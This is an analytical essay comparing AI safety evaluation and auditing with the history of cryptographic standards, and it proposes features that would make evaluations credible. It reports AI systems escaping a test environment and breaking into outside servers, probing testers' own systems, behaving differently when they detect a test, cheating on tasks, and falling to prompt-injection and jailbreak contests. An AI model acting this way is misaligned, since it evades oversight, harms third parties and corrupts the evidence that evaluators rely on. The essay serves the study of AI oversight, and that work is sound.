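| What they saw | The classified design, NSA staff and the results of their own tests | Anthropic's internal report | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Time | About five weeks | A "relatively lightweight" review | Eleven weeks |
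| What they could publish | Their findings, without the cipher | Anything Anthropic did not veto or redact | Their main conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
| Whether others could repeat the work | Only after the NSA released the cipher in 1998 | Only by judging the public version of the report | Mostly not |

The SKIPJACK panel had better access than METR's October reviewers, who had only Anthropic's written account.

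METR's review is also more persuasive because the SKIPJACK panel endorsed the cipher, which is what the government wanted to hear. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, but METR reports that the company removed nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. A company that used its veto to protect its image would probably have objected to the phrase "far from adequate". Still, readers can't tell from one published review whether a company with a veto has blocked others.

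Anthropic has since given up the veto. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops and desks. Under the new terms, Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

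The November study shows how much a company can withhold even from a report by people working inside it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

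Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

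On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Is METR independent?

Anthropic wrote that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard fairly well. It took no payment for the November study and received only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

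In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, and money is only part of the reason. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

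The last objection is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave, and its regulator can order changes, while METR can only publish. METR's published criticism suggests that friendship hasn't silenced it, although outsiders can't know what stricter reviewers would have written.

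The SKIPJACK panel could at least test the cipher against known attacks, but AI reviewers, however independent, would still lack an agreed way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself made public, since people can't develop safety standards from judgements they can't examine.

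### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers inside a company also depend on its employees to tell them where to look. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI dismissed three researchers, and that some of the material they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

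OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not go into detail.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said nobody had given him more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep it possible to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' open letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

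Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have broken a rule while doing his job in good faith, especially if the rule was unclear. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the policy and what the researchers shared.

The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whoever is right. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers warned of a chilling effect. An employee who knows about a problem but isn't sure what the rules allow may now decide to say nothing to METR. The reviewers would then be less likely to find serious problems, and a clean report from them would be weaker evidence that there are none. A similar restriction kept Don Johnson from publicly discussing a safer version of Dual EC.

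California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities or to people with authority inside the company, but it doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, but outsiders don't yet know how the company would treat an employee who told METR something damaging.

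### When the vendor pays the tester

METR's unpaid arrangement would be hard to extend to every developer and every model. Governments faced the same problem when they wanted someone to test the security of commercial computers. Stewart Baker, the former NSA general counsel who defended Clipper, has written that the testing was a partial success at best.

In 1983 a centre at the NSA published the Orange Book, a set of criteria that graded the security of computer systems from D up to A1. At first, government evaluators tested products without charging vendors, so vendors' money didn't influence the grades, but vendors had to wait a long time for results. Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and received its grade in late 1999, shortly before Microsoft released the next version.

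Vendors selling abroad also had to satisfy different rules in Europe and Canada. In the 1990s the United States, Canada and four European countries merged their rules into the Common Criteria, which work roughly as follows:

1. The vendor writes a "security target", a document that sets out what the product should protect, against which threats and under what conditions.
2. The vendor chooses a level of scrutiny, from 1 to 7. A higher level means a more thorough examination, which isn't the same as a more secure product.
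3. The vendor hires a laboratory that the government has accredited. The laboratory examines the product and its documents and looks for weaknesses.
4. A national agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. In the United States, NIST and the NSA set up the agency together, and the NSA now runs it.
5. Other member governments recognise the certificate, so the vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each country.

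The first weakness is that the vendor strongly influences what the laboratory tests. Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in October 2002. It was tested against requirements written for settings where users were not hostile and any attempts to break in would be casual. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have expected protection from people like Blaster's author.

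The vendor also chooses the laboratory that does the testing. Ross Anderson, a designer of Serpent, argued in 2001 that vendors would shop around for the most lenient one. A laboratory that finds too many problems may lose its next contract, and the buyers who would benefit from strict testing aren't its customers.

Accredited laboratories can miss serious flaws even when they show no favouritism. In 2017 researchers led by a Czech university found that chips made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys for years. An attacker could compute a 2,048-bit secret key from the public one for roughly $20,000 to $40,000 of computing. Some of the chips had Common Criteria certificates, and Estonia had put them in about 750,000 identity cards. Infineon had kept its key-generation method secret, so the researchers worked out the flaw from the keys the chips produced.

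Defenders of the scheme make a reasonable case that products would be worse without it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that evaluations had uncovered flaws, led vendors to improve how they developed software and given agencies more confidence in what they bought. It also found that the programme had no good measures of its own effectiveness. Supporters often cite smart cards, where laboratories, chip makers and government agencies in Europe keep a shared, regularly updated list of attacks to try. (Infineon's chips are an awkward exception.)

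Mutual recognition has lasted, though governments have narrowed it. Five countries signed the first agreement in 1998, and about thirty now take part. China and Russia do not. Members originally accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products tested against requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories had written together. A common test gives vendors less room to choose an easy test and makes results from different laboratories easier to compare.

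Baker's verdict seems fair. The Common Criteria saved vendors from repeating evaluations and raised the minimum standard for some products, but a certificate often meant less than buyers assumed.

### Laws that require audits

AI companies mostly choose their outside reviewers voluntarily. Anthropic and other developers pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Some governments now require more.

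| Place | What large developers must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | No annual outside audit |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual outside audit |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar duties | An independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 |
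| European Union | Follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can evaluate models itself |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first from any state to require annual independent audits. New York relies on disclosure and fines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. The law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

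If developers in Illinois choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as the Common Criteria laboratories do. They will also face Cotra's problem. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its published safety framework, interview staff and confirm that the monitoring software was switched on, but there is no agreed way yet to check whether the framework is good enough.

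## Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Six differences limit how far the lessons of DES, AES and Dual EC apply to AI. One is that cryptographers agree on what counts as breaking a cipher, whereas auditors of AI companies have no agreed measure of safety. Some of the six matter less than they first seem to.

### What counts as a break

Cryptographers define security as a game between an attacker and a referee. A common version for encryption goes like this:

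1. The referee picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker may ask the referee to encrypt any messages he likes, now or later in the game.
3. The attacker hands over two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin and encrypts one of them.
4. The attacker guesses which one it was.

Anyone can win half the time by guessing. The scheme is broken if an attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more often. Guessing would produce 600 or more wins in 1,000 games less than once in a billion attempts, so the scheme's designers can't dismiss such a result as luck.

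| | Encryption game | Typical AI safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The attacker, who can adapt as he goes | The benchmark's makers, usually in advance |
| What counts as a failure | The attacker guesses right noticeably more than half the time | A person or another AI model judges an answer harmful |
| Example of a result | 600 wins in 1,000 games | Refused 98% of harmful prompts |

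Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 38% tie their definitions or measures of harm to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Just 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to its users. They sorted the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as rough.

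Cryptographers did not always have such a precise definition. NIST adopted DES in 1977, five years before Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the ideas behind this game. Nobody has proved that AES is secure in this sense, and a sound cipher can still fail in use. If a program uses AES to encrypt each 16-byte block separately, identical messages always produce identical output. The attacker can then win every game by asking for the encryption of one of his two messages and comparing it with the ciphertext he has to identify. The game also doesn't cover attackers who steal the key from a laptop.

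AI testers can get some of the same precision by asking narrower questions. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) say there is no agreement on what makes a good evaluation, and recommend starting from the decision the test should inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. The model could be considered dangerous if it writes malicious code that spreads between machines on the network, usually without standard security software detecting it.

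Experts could probably agree on whether a model had done that. Gekker and colleagues want them to settle the threshold while designing the test, which would avoid the kind of argument NIST had over SHA-3. Testers can define a particular dangerous ability almost as exactly as cryptographers define a break, even though "safe" will stay vague.

### Years of attack on the same design

AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack of the past 25 years is still evidence that it is secure. Suppose reviewers have a 2% chance each month of finding a certain flaw. They would have a 99.8% chance of finding it over 25 years, but only an 11% chance of finding it in an AI model that is replaced after six months.

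Findings about models also go out of date quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching US models within a few months. In November, a researcher who writes as peralice posted that models often keep cheating on tasks even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 behaved differently.

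Cryptographers have a milder version of this problem, because the products around a cipher change even when the cipher doesn't. An intruder could compromise Juniper's firewalls by replacing one constant. But attack methods often remain useful beyond the design they were made for. Differential cryptanalysis worked against FEAL, and designers have tested new ciphers against it ever since. AI testers can also try an old attack on a new model and find out with little effort if it no longer works.

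*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, that outside evaluators judge whether a company's alignment techniques will still work on its models in three, six and twelve months. This would require a lot of computing power, and evaluators about as skilled as senior alignment researchers. It would also be a forecast, which people did not need in order to trust AES. A model's clean record is therefore much weaker evidence than a cipher's, however good the reviewers are.

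### A cipher cannot notice a test

Safety testers assume that a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that this assumption fails if the model can tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model could then follow one policy in tests and another in real work, even on identical tasks.

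In March 2026 OpenAI described how this awareness had grown while it trained its model o3. During one stretch of training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had not included alignment tests. The model reasoned this way both when it behaved well and when it behaved badly.

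Later safety training made some results harder to interpret. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, its rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% by the time of release. The share of runs in which it wrote about graders or oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the graders.

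Knowing that it is being tested does not always improve a model's safety score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose moved its score substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved the score substantially in the other. Some models had apparently guessed the purpose wrong and acted on that guess.

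Fable 5.2 did behave differently when told plainly that it was in a test. In peralice's experiment, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

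A cipher can't do any of this, but cryptographers have also met a design that looked harmless in tests. Shumow and Ferguson found the backdoor in Dual EC, a random number generator, by reading its design, and nobody could have found it by studying the generator's output. Researchers can't yet read a model's intentions from its billions of internal numbers in a comparable way, so they depend much more on watching what it does.

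Evaluators can at least measure how realistic their tests are. Britain's AISI built a tool that simulates realistic working environments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute used a method much like the cryptographers' guessing game. It gave models records of coding work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On ordinary tasks, every model did little better than chance.

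The results were worse for the most important tests, which checked whether models would sabotage safety research. When asked, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 could pick out these tests. The institute acknowledged that this complicates its findings.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI tried to imitate real use as a whole. Models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulation as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. The simulation also predicted how often a new model would misbehave after release. It was most useful for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it beat a forecast based on earlier real use in 8 of 11 cases.

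This is probably the best answer so far, though it will help less with rare disasters, because the situations that would cause them seldom arise in ordinary use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. The history of encryption standards teaches little about evaluation awareness, which I think is the most serious gap in the comparison.

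### How often and how badly

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published an attack on it. If governments withdrew AI models whenever someone published a successful attack, none would be left to use. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, states that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried.

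The effort required had grown, however. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around a model's safety rules, took minutes on one generation of models and several hours on a later one. The government calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. A cipher designer could get the same improvement by adding about five bits to the key, and AES keys have at least 128. Breaking AES would take an impossible amount of work, while a skilled person may need only a few hours to get around a model's safeguards.

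Since every model fails sometimes, people need to know how often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on AISI's hacking tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five sometimes broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its monitoring software may have missed some cases.

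A rate can also hide the case that matters most. In one of the institute's tests, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt did no damage, but few people would equate it with an ordinary shortcut.

The harm also depends on how many people use the model. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The study still estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough assumptions about who uses which chatbot and how often.

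They also turned a failure rate into money, using GPT-4 Turbo's results on copyright requests from a benchmark called HarmBench:

- A medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and perhaps 1% of them, or 36,000, try to trick the model into breaking copyright.
- The model fails on 0.6% of those, which is 216 failures.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, so the platform can expect one every two or three years.
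- At an average of $31,591 in damages, the expected cost is about $14,000 a year.

Yu and colleagues offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows how a buyer could compare a 0.6% failure rate with other business risks, which they could not do from the benchmark score alone.

Cryptographers recognize that some breaks are more serious than others. The differential attack on DES counted as a break, but it needed far too many chosen messages to threaten users, for whom the short key was a greater risk. They also state how much work the best known attack takes, and AI testers can do the same. A buyer learns more from "skilled testers needed six hours" than from "the model resisted 98% of attacks", at least if the testers also disclose what access they had.

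### Who may examine the model

Anyone can download the AES specification and attack it on a laptop, but AI companies decide who examines their models and usually set the terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, describes six weeks of on-site work under conditions that Transluce had negotiated with the company.

When outsiders can test a model matters as much as whether they are allowed to. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Companies use models internally long before then. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such late tests could not have caught problems like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

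The cost of computing power is another obstacle. Peralice tried only one change of wording on Fable 5.2 because the runs were expensive. A university group with a good idea may not be able to afford enough runs to separate a real effect from chance.

This secrecy is a choice, as it was with SKIPJACK, and companies could reverse much of it without new science. Outsiders can already study open-weight models as closely as they like, and these are only some months behind the best closed ones. Methods developed on them will often work on other models. But even a skilled tester still needs the owner's help to find out whether a particular closed model is dangerous.

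### Tests that can do harm

Researchers published their attacks on MAGENTA and Rainbow without endangering anyone, because people were not yet relying on either scheme. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a poison can't publish the full evidence as freely, because it includes the recipe. Once people have copied the recipe, withdrawing the model doesn't make it any less dangerous, whereas a published attack on a cipher becomes mostly useless when the cipher is replaced.

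Some tests are dangerous even if nobody publishes them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test because real attackers have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed their design, and it could resume most of its work.

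Safer tests may be less informative. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with internet access can look up a known flaw instead of finding it, but without access it no longer resembles a real attacker.

Publishing can be dangerous in cryptography too. IBM hid its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis for about twenty years, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding details of the weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026. In both cases the companies could have told outsiders more without giving away the method. Similarly, AI testers can usually publish the threshold, the kind of task, the number of attempts and the result, and withhold the few answers that would help someone do harm.

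### Borrowed authority

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) object to companies and governments talking about AI tests as if they were standards. They argue that people accept technical standards because experts in the subject and people with a stake in the result have worked towards agreement under known rules. Companies and research groups mostly release AI tests one by one, often with little concern for conflicts of interest, so calling these tests standards gives them unearned authority.

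In other fields, an evaluation checks whether a product meets an existing standard, but AI evaluations have come first and taken the place of standards. A company that writes a test for child safety or political bias can present itself as an expert on those subjects, and its test as a reason to leave regulation to the industry. Abdu and Jacobs also cite the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, which put "Standards" in the name of a body that mainly does evaluations.

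They warn that simply making evaluations more like standards could make the tests look even more authoritative while hiding the same political choices. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations are run, and they want the public and experts in the harms concerned to have a say.

The warning about borrowed authority is correct, and it also applies to cryptography. A company could run an "AES-style contest" with its own judges and a narrow set of questions, and benefit from some of NIST's reputation without doing the work that earned it.

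I think consensus gets too much credit. A banking committee and ISO both worked by consensus, and both accepted Dual EC. NIST chose AES itself, without a binding vote, and people trusted the choice because anyone could attack the entries and read NIST's reasons. Consensus helped the experts who stopped Simon and Speck, but that dispute lasted three and a half years. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time, so testers can't wait for a finished standard before measuring anything.

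Abdu and Jacobs argue more convincingly that choosing what to measure is partly a political decision. CAISI's test for Chinese Communist Party narratives is an obvious example. Cryptographers could usually avoid such decisions because almost everyone wants the same thing from a cipher. Clipper was an exception. Five experts could report that its cipher, SKIPJACK, was strong, but they could not settle whether the police should be able to listen in.

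## Features that would make AI safety evaluations credible

The history of cryptographic standards suggests seven features that would make AI safety evaluations easier to believe. Testers could adopt most of them now, and some already have. Each requires spending time or money, or giving up some secrecy.

### Criteria published before results

NIST published its criteria for AES before it had any entries. Before testing any model, an AI tester can similarly announce what the test measures, what counts as a failure and what the pass mark is.

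The main US guidance on automated benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft and asks evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring.

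Testers rarely seem to publish their plans before running a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 public results from 635 benchmarks and found no links to a plan filed beforehand. That probably exaggerates the problem, since the database was new and few people had had a chance to add a link.

Early publication helps companies train for the test and commits the tester to rules that may turn out badly.

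### Open attack on the model and the test

Public contests already pay people to attack AI models. The security company Gray Swan ran the two largest in the table, with money from the British government's institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, and Dziemian and colleagues describe the second.

| | Agent contest, 2025 | Hidden-instruction contest, published 2026 | APort Vault, 2026 |
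|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 | One simulated bank |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 | 1,128 sessions |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 | 4,371 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | None at the hardest level |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 | $6,500 |

In the second contest, competitors hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read while working for a user. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names so that competitors could not single out a company. Attacks kept succeeding at a steady rate until the contest ended, so the competitors had evidently not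 run out of ideas.

Both big contests paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. The attacks also remain useful after the contests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks effective against the best-defended models often worked on weaker ones too. But competitors chose their own targets, and a few skilled people found many of the attacks, so the success rates allow only a rough comparison between models.

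Small bounties prove much less. *APort Vault* (2026) reports that nobody won the $5,000 prize for stealing from the hardest level of a simulated bank during the live event. There were 853 attempts at that level. If they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.35%, and a thief who tried 1,000 times at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

These contests mainly test the models, though in 2025 competitors could appeal against an automatic judgement to experts from the British and American institutes (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues attacked the tests themselves. Their program looked for ways to score well on ten popular agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any of the tasks. On four benchmarks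 with sound basic designs, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%.

A tester that keeps its questions secret can't open the whole test to attack, but it can publish the scoring software and some practice tasks, and pay people who find ways to fool them. This delays the test by a few weeks, and someone who finds a good trick may save it for later instead of reporting it.

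### No stake in the outcome

The NSA stayed out of the AES contest, but few organisers or advisers in AI testing are as detached. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper on the hidden-instruction contest, which tested all three companies' models. Rival companies can check one another for favouritism, but none of them benefits from a contest that embarrasses the whole industry.

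CAISI has a different conflict of interest because NIST also gives it the job of promoting American AI abroad (NIST, 2026). NIST follows a stricter rule in ARIA, another of its AI testing programmes. It explains in an FAQ that it tests only systems submitted by their owners and, as a neutral party, does not select them itself. CAISI, by contrast, tests Chinese models because a White House plan requires it.

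NIST launched another neutral programme, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It uses private data, takes models first come, first served, and will publish scores with their uncertainty. It started with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video, so the programme does not yet test safety.

A safety tester could not rely on submissions, as cryptographic competitions do, because the developer of a dangerous model might not submit it. The tester could instead announce a rule in advance, such as testing every model from any country that scores above a certain level on a public benchmark. A levy on all large developers could pay for the testing without letting any of them choose the tester.

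### A recorded origin for every arbitrary choice

A benchmark's makers can provide the kind of record missing from the NIST curves by publishing a log of the tasks they wrote and dropped, the thresholds they considered and the models they tried along the way. Dziemian and colleagues give a small example. They used an AI judge to score each agent's final answer from 0 to 10, and disclosed that they had set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier contests, without tuning it to the new data.

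Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of benchmark results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on an answer's length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

Evaluation Cards are meant to make gaps in benchmark reporting visible. Each card combines a description of the benchmark with records of test runs, and flags whether others could repeat the result, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether the scores are comparable. Researchers see which settings are missing, while officials see a summary in plain language. The cards don't grade companies, so the only consequence of leaving a field blank is embarrassment.

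Keeping good records and checking them takes time and money. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes volunteers who try to match published scores to within 5% but often fail because the original authors left out settings. To save money, many run only 10–20% of the questions or stop at $100.

### Experts who can reject an intelligence agency's advice

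After Dual EC, NIST's advisory committee suggested that outside cryptographers could help the agency judge the NSA's advice. By contrast, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the June executive order on AI model testing, sets up a classified benchmark of hacking ability and has the NSA's director decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST is only one of the bodies consulted on the benchmark, so it cannot overrule the NSA.

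The NSA has good reason to keep the tasks secret, but the secrecy extends well beyond them. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". By contrast, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (Cooley, 2026) notes that the European Union publishes its criteria for classifying AI systems by risk.

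Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. It calls on the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a designation, what standard of evidence applies and how the director decides. A panel of outside experts with security clearances could check the rest, provided it could disagree publicly without revealing why. Such experts are scarce, and foreigners would have little reason to trust an all-American panel.

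### Published answers to objections

NIST now publicly answers formal comments on its cryptographic standards. CAISI, however, wrote that it "does not plan to publish this feedback" on AI 800-2, although people might obtain some of it through public records laws. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is public because the researchers posted it themselves. Another NIST draft on AI testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), says only that the agency "may release comments".

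This would be the easiest feature to fix. Some companies would share less if everyone could read their submissions, so CAISI could accept confidential attachments and publish a summary of each.

### A date for review or withdrawal

An expiry date makes the tester decide whether to renew a test, so a flawed test is less likely to stay in use the way Dual EC did. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. Most benchmarks have no such plan, and Reuel and colleagues found none whose record showed whether its makers still maintained it.

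To keep scores comparable over time, testers can run the old and new versions of a benchmark on the same few models, which roughly doubles the work of testing those models.

### Which features have evidence behind them

| Feature | Evidence from cryptography | Evidence from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria before results | People accepted AES but objected when NIST changed SHA-3's terms | Mostly guidance so far |
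| Open attack | Researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE before NIST standardised them | Contests broke every model, and attacks on benchmarks led to repairs |
| No stake in the outcome | The NSA's absence made AES easier to trust | OpenAI's hidden role hurt trust in FrontierMath |
| Recorded origins | Suspicion of the NIST curves lasted until someone traced the seeds | Missing settings stop people from repeating results |
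| Independent expertise | NIST lacked it and accepted Dual EC | A proposal |
| Published answers | NIST never had to explain why it kept Dual EC | A proposal |
| Review date | Dual EC outlived the warnings | A proposal, apart from plans for regular contests |

There is better evidence that these features expose flaws than that they win trust. AES had several of them at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed to its reputation.

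### What each audience wants

AI companies want testers to protect their secrets and treat all competitors equally. The executive order promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, but the government's testing group had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use. A critic in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says most of the companies' staff lack security clearances, so researchers may not know whether the order covers the model they are training.

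Treating all models equally is difficult. In the hidden-instruction contest, extended reasoning was switched off in most models, to be fair to those without it, but left on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last. Nothing suggests that the setting caused this result, but Google could reasonably ask whether it did.

**Foreign governments** want to help design the tests and to have the means to run them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that the executive order lets the US government see new models before any other partner, under a classified threshold. The contest organisers shared more, but unequally. They gave all their data to the British and American institutes, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Everyone else got the software and 95 attacks on an open-weight Chinese model,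 and could request a test on the full set.

The public wants to know who paid, what failed and what the tester withheld. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's results on "institutional faith". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for records of the US framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents. Lawfare cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI published reports on Chinese models again in July.

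### Where the demands conflict

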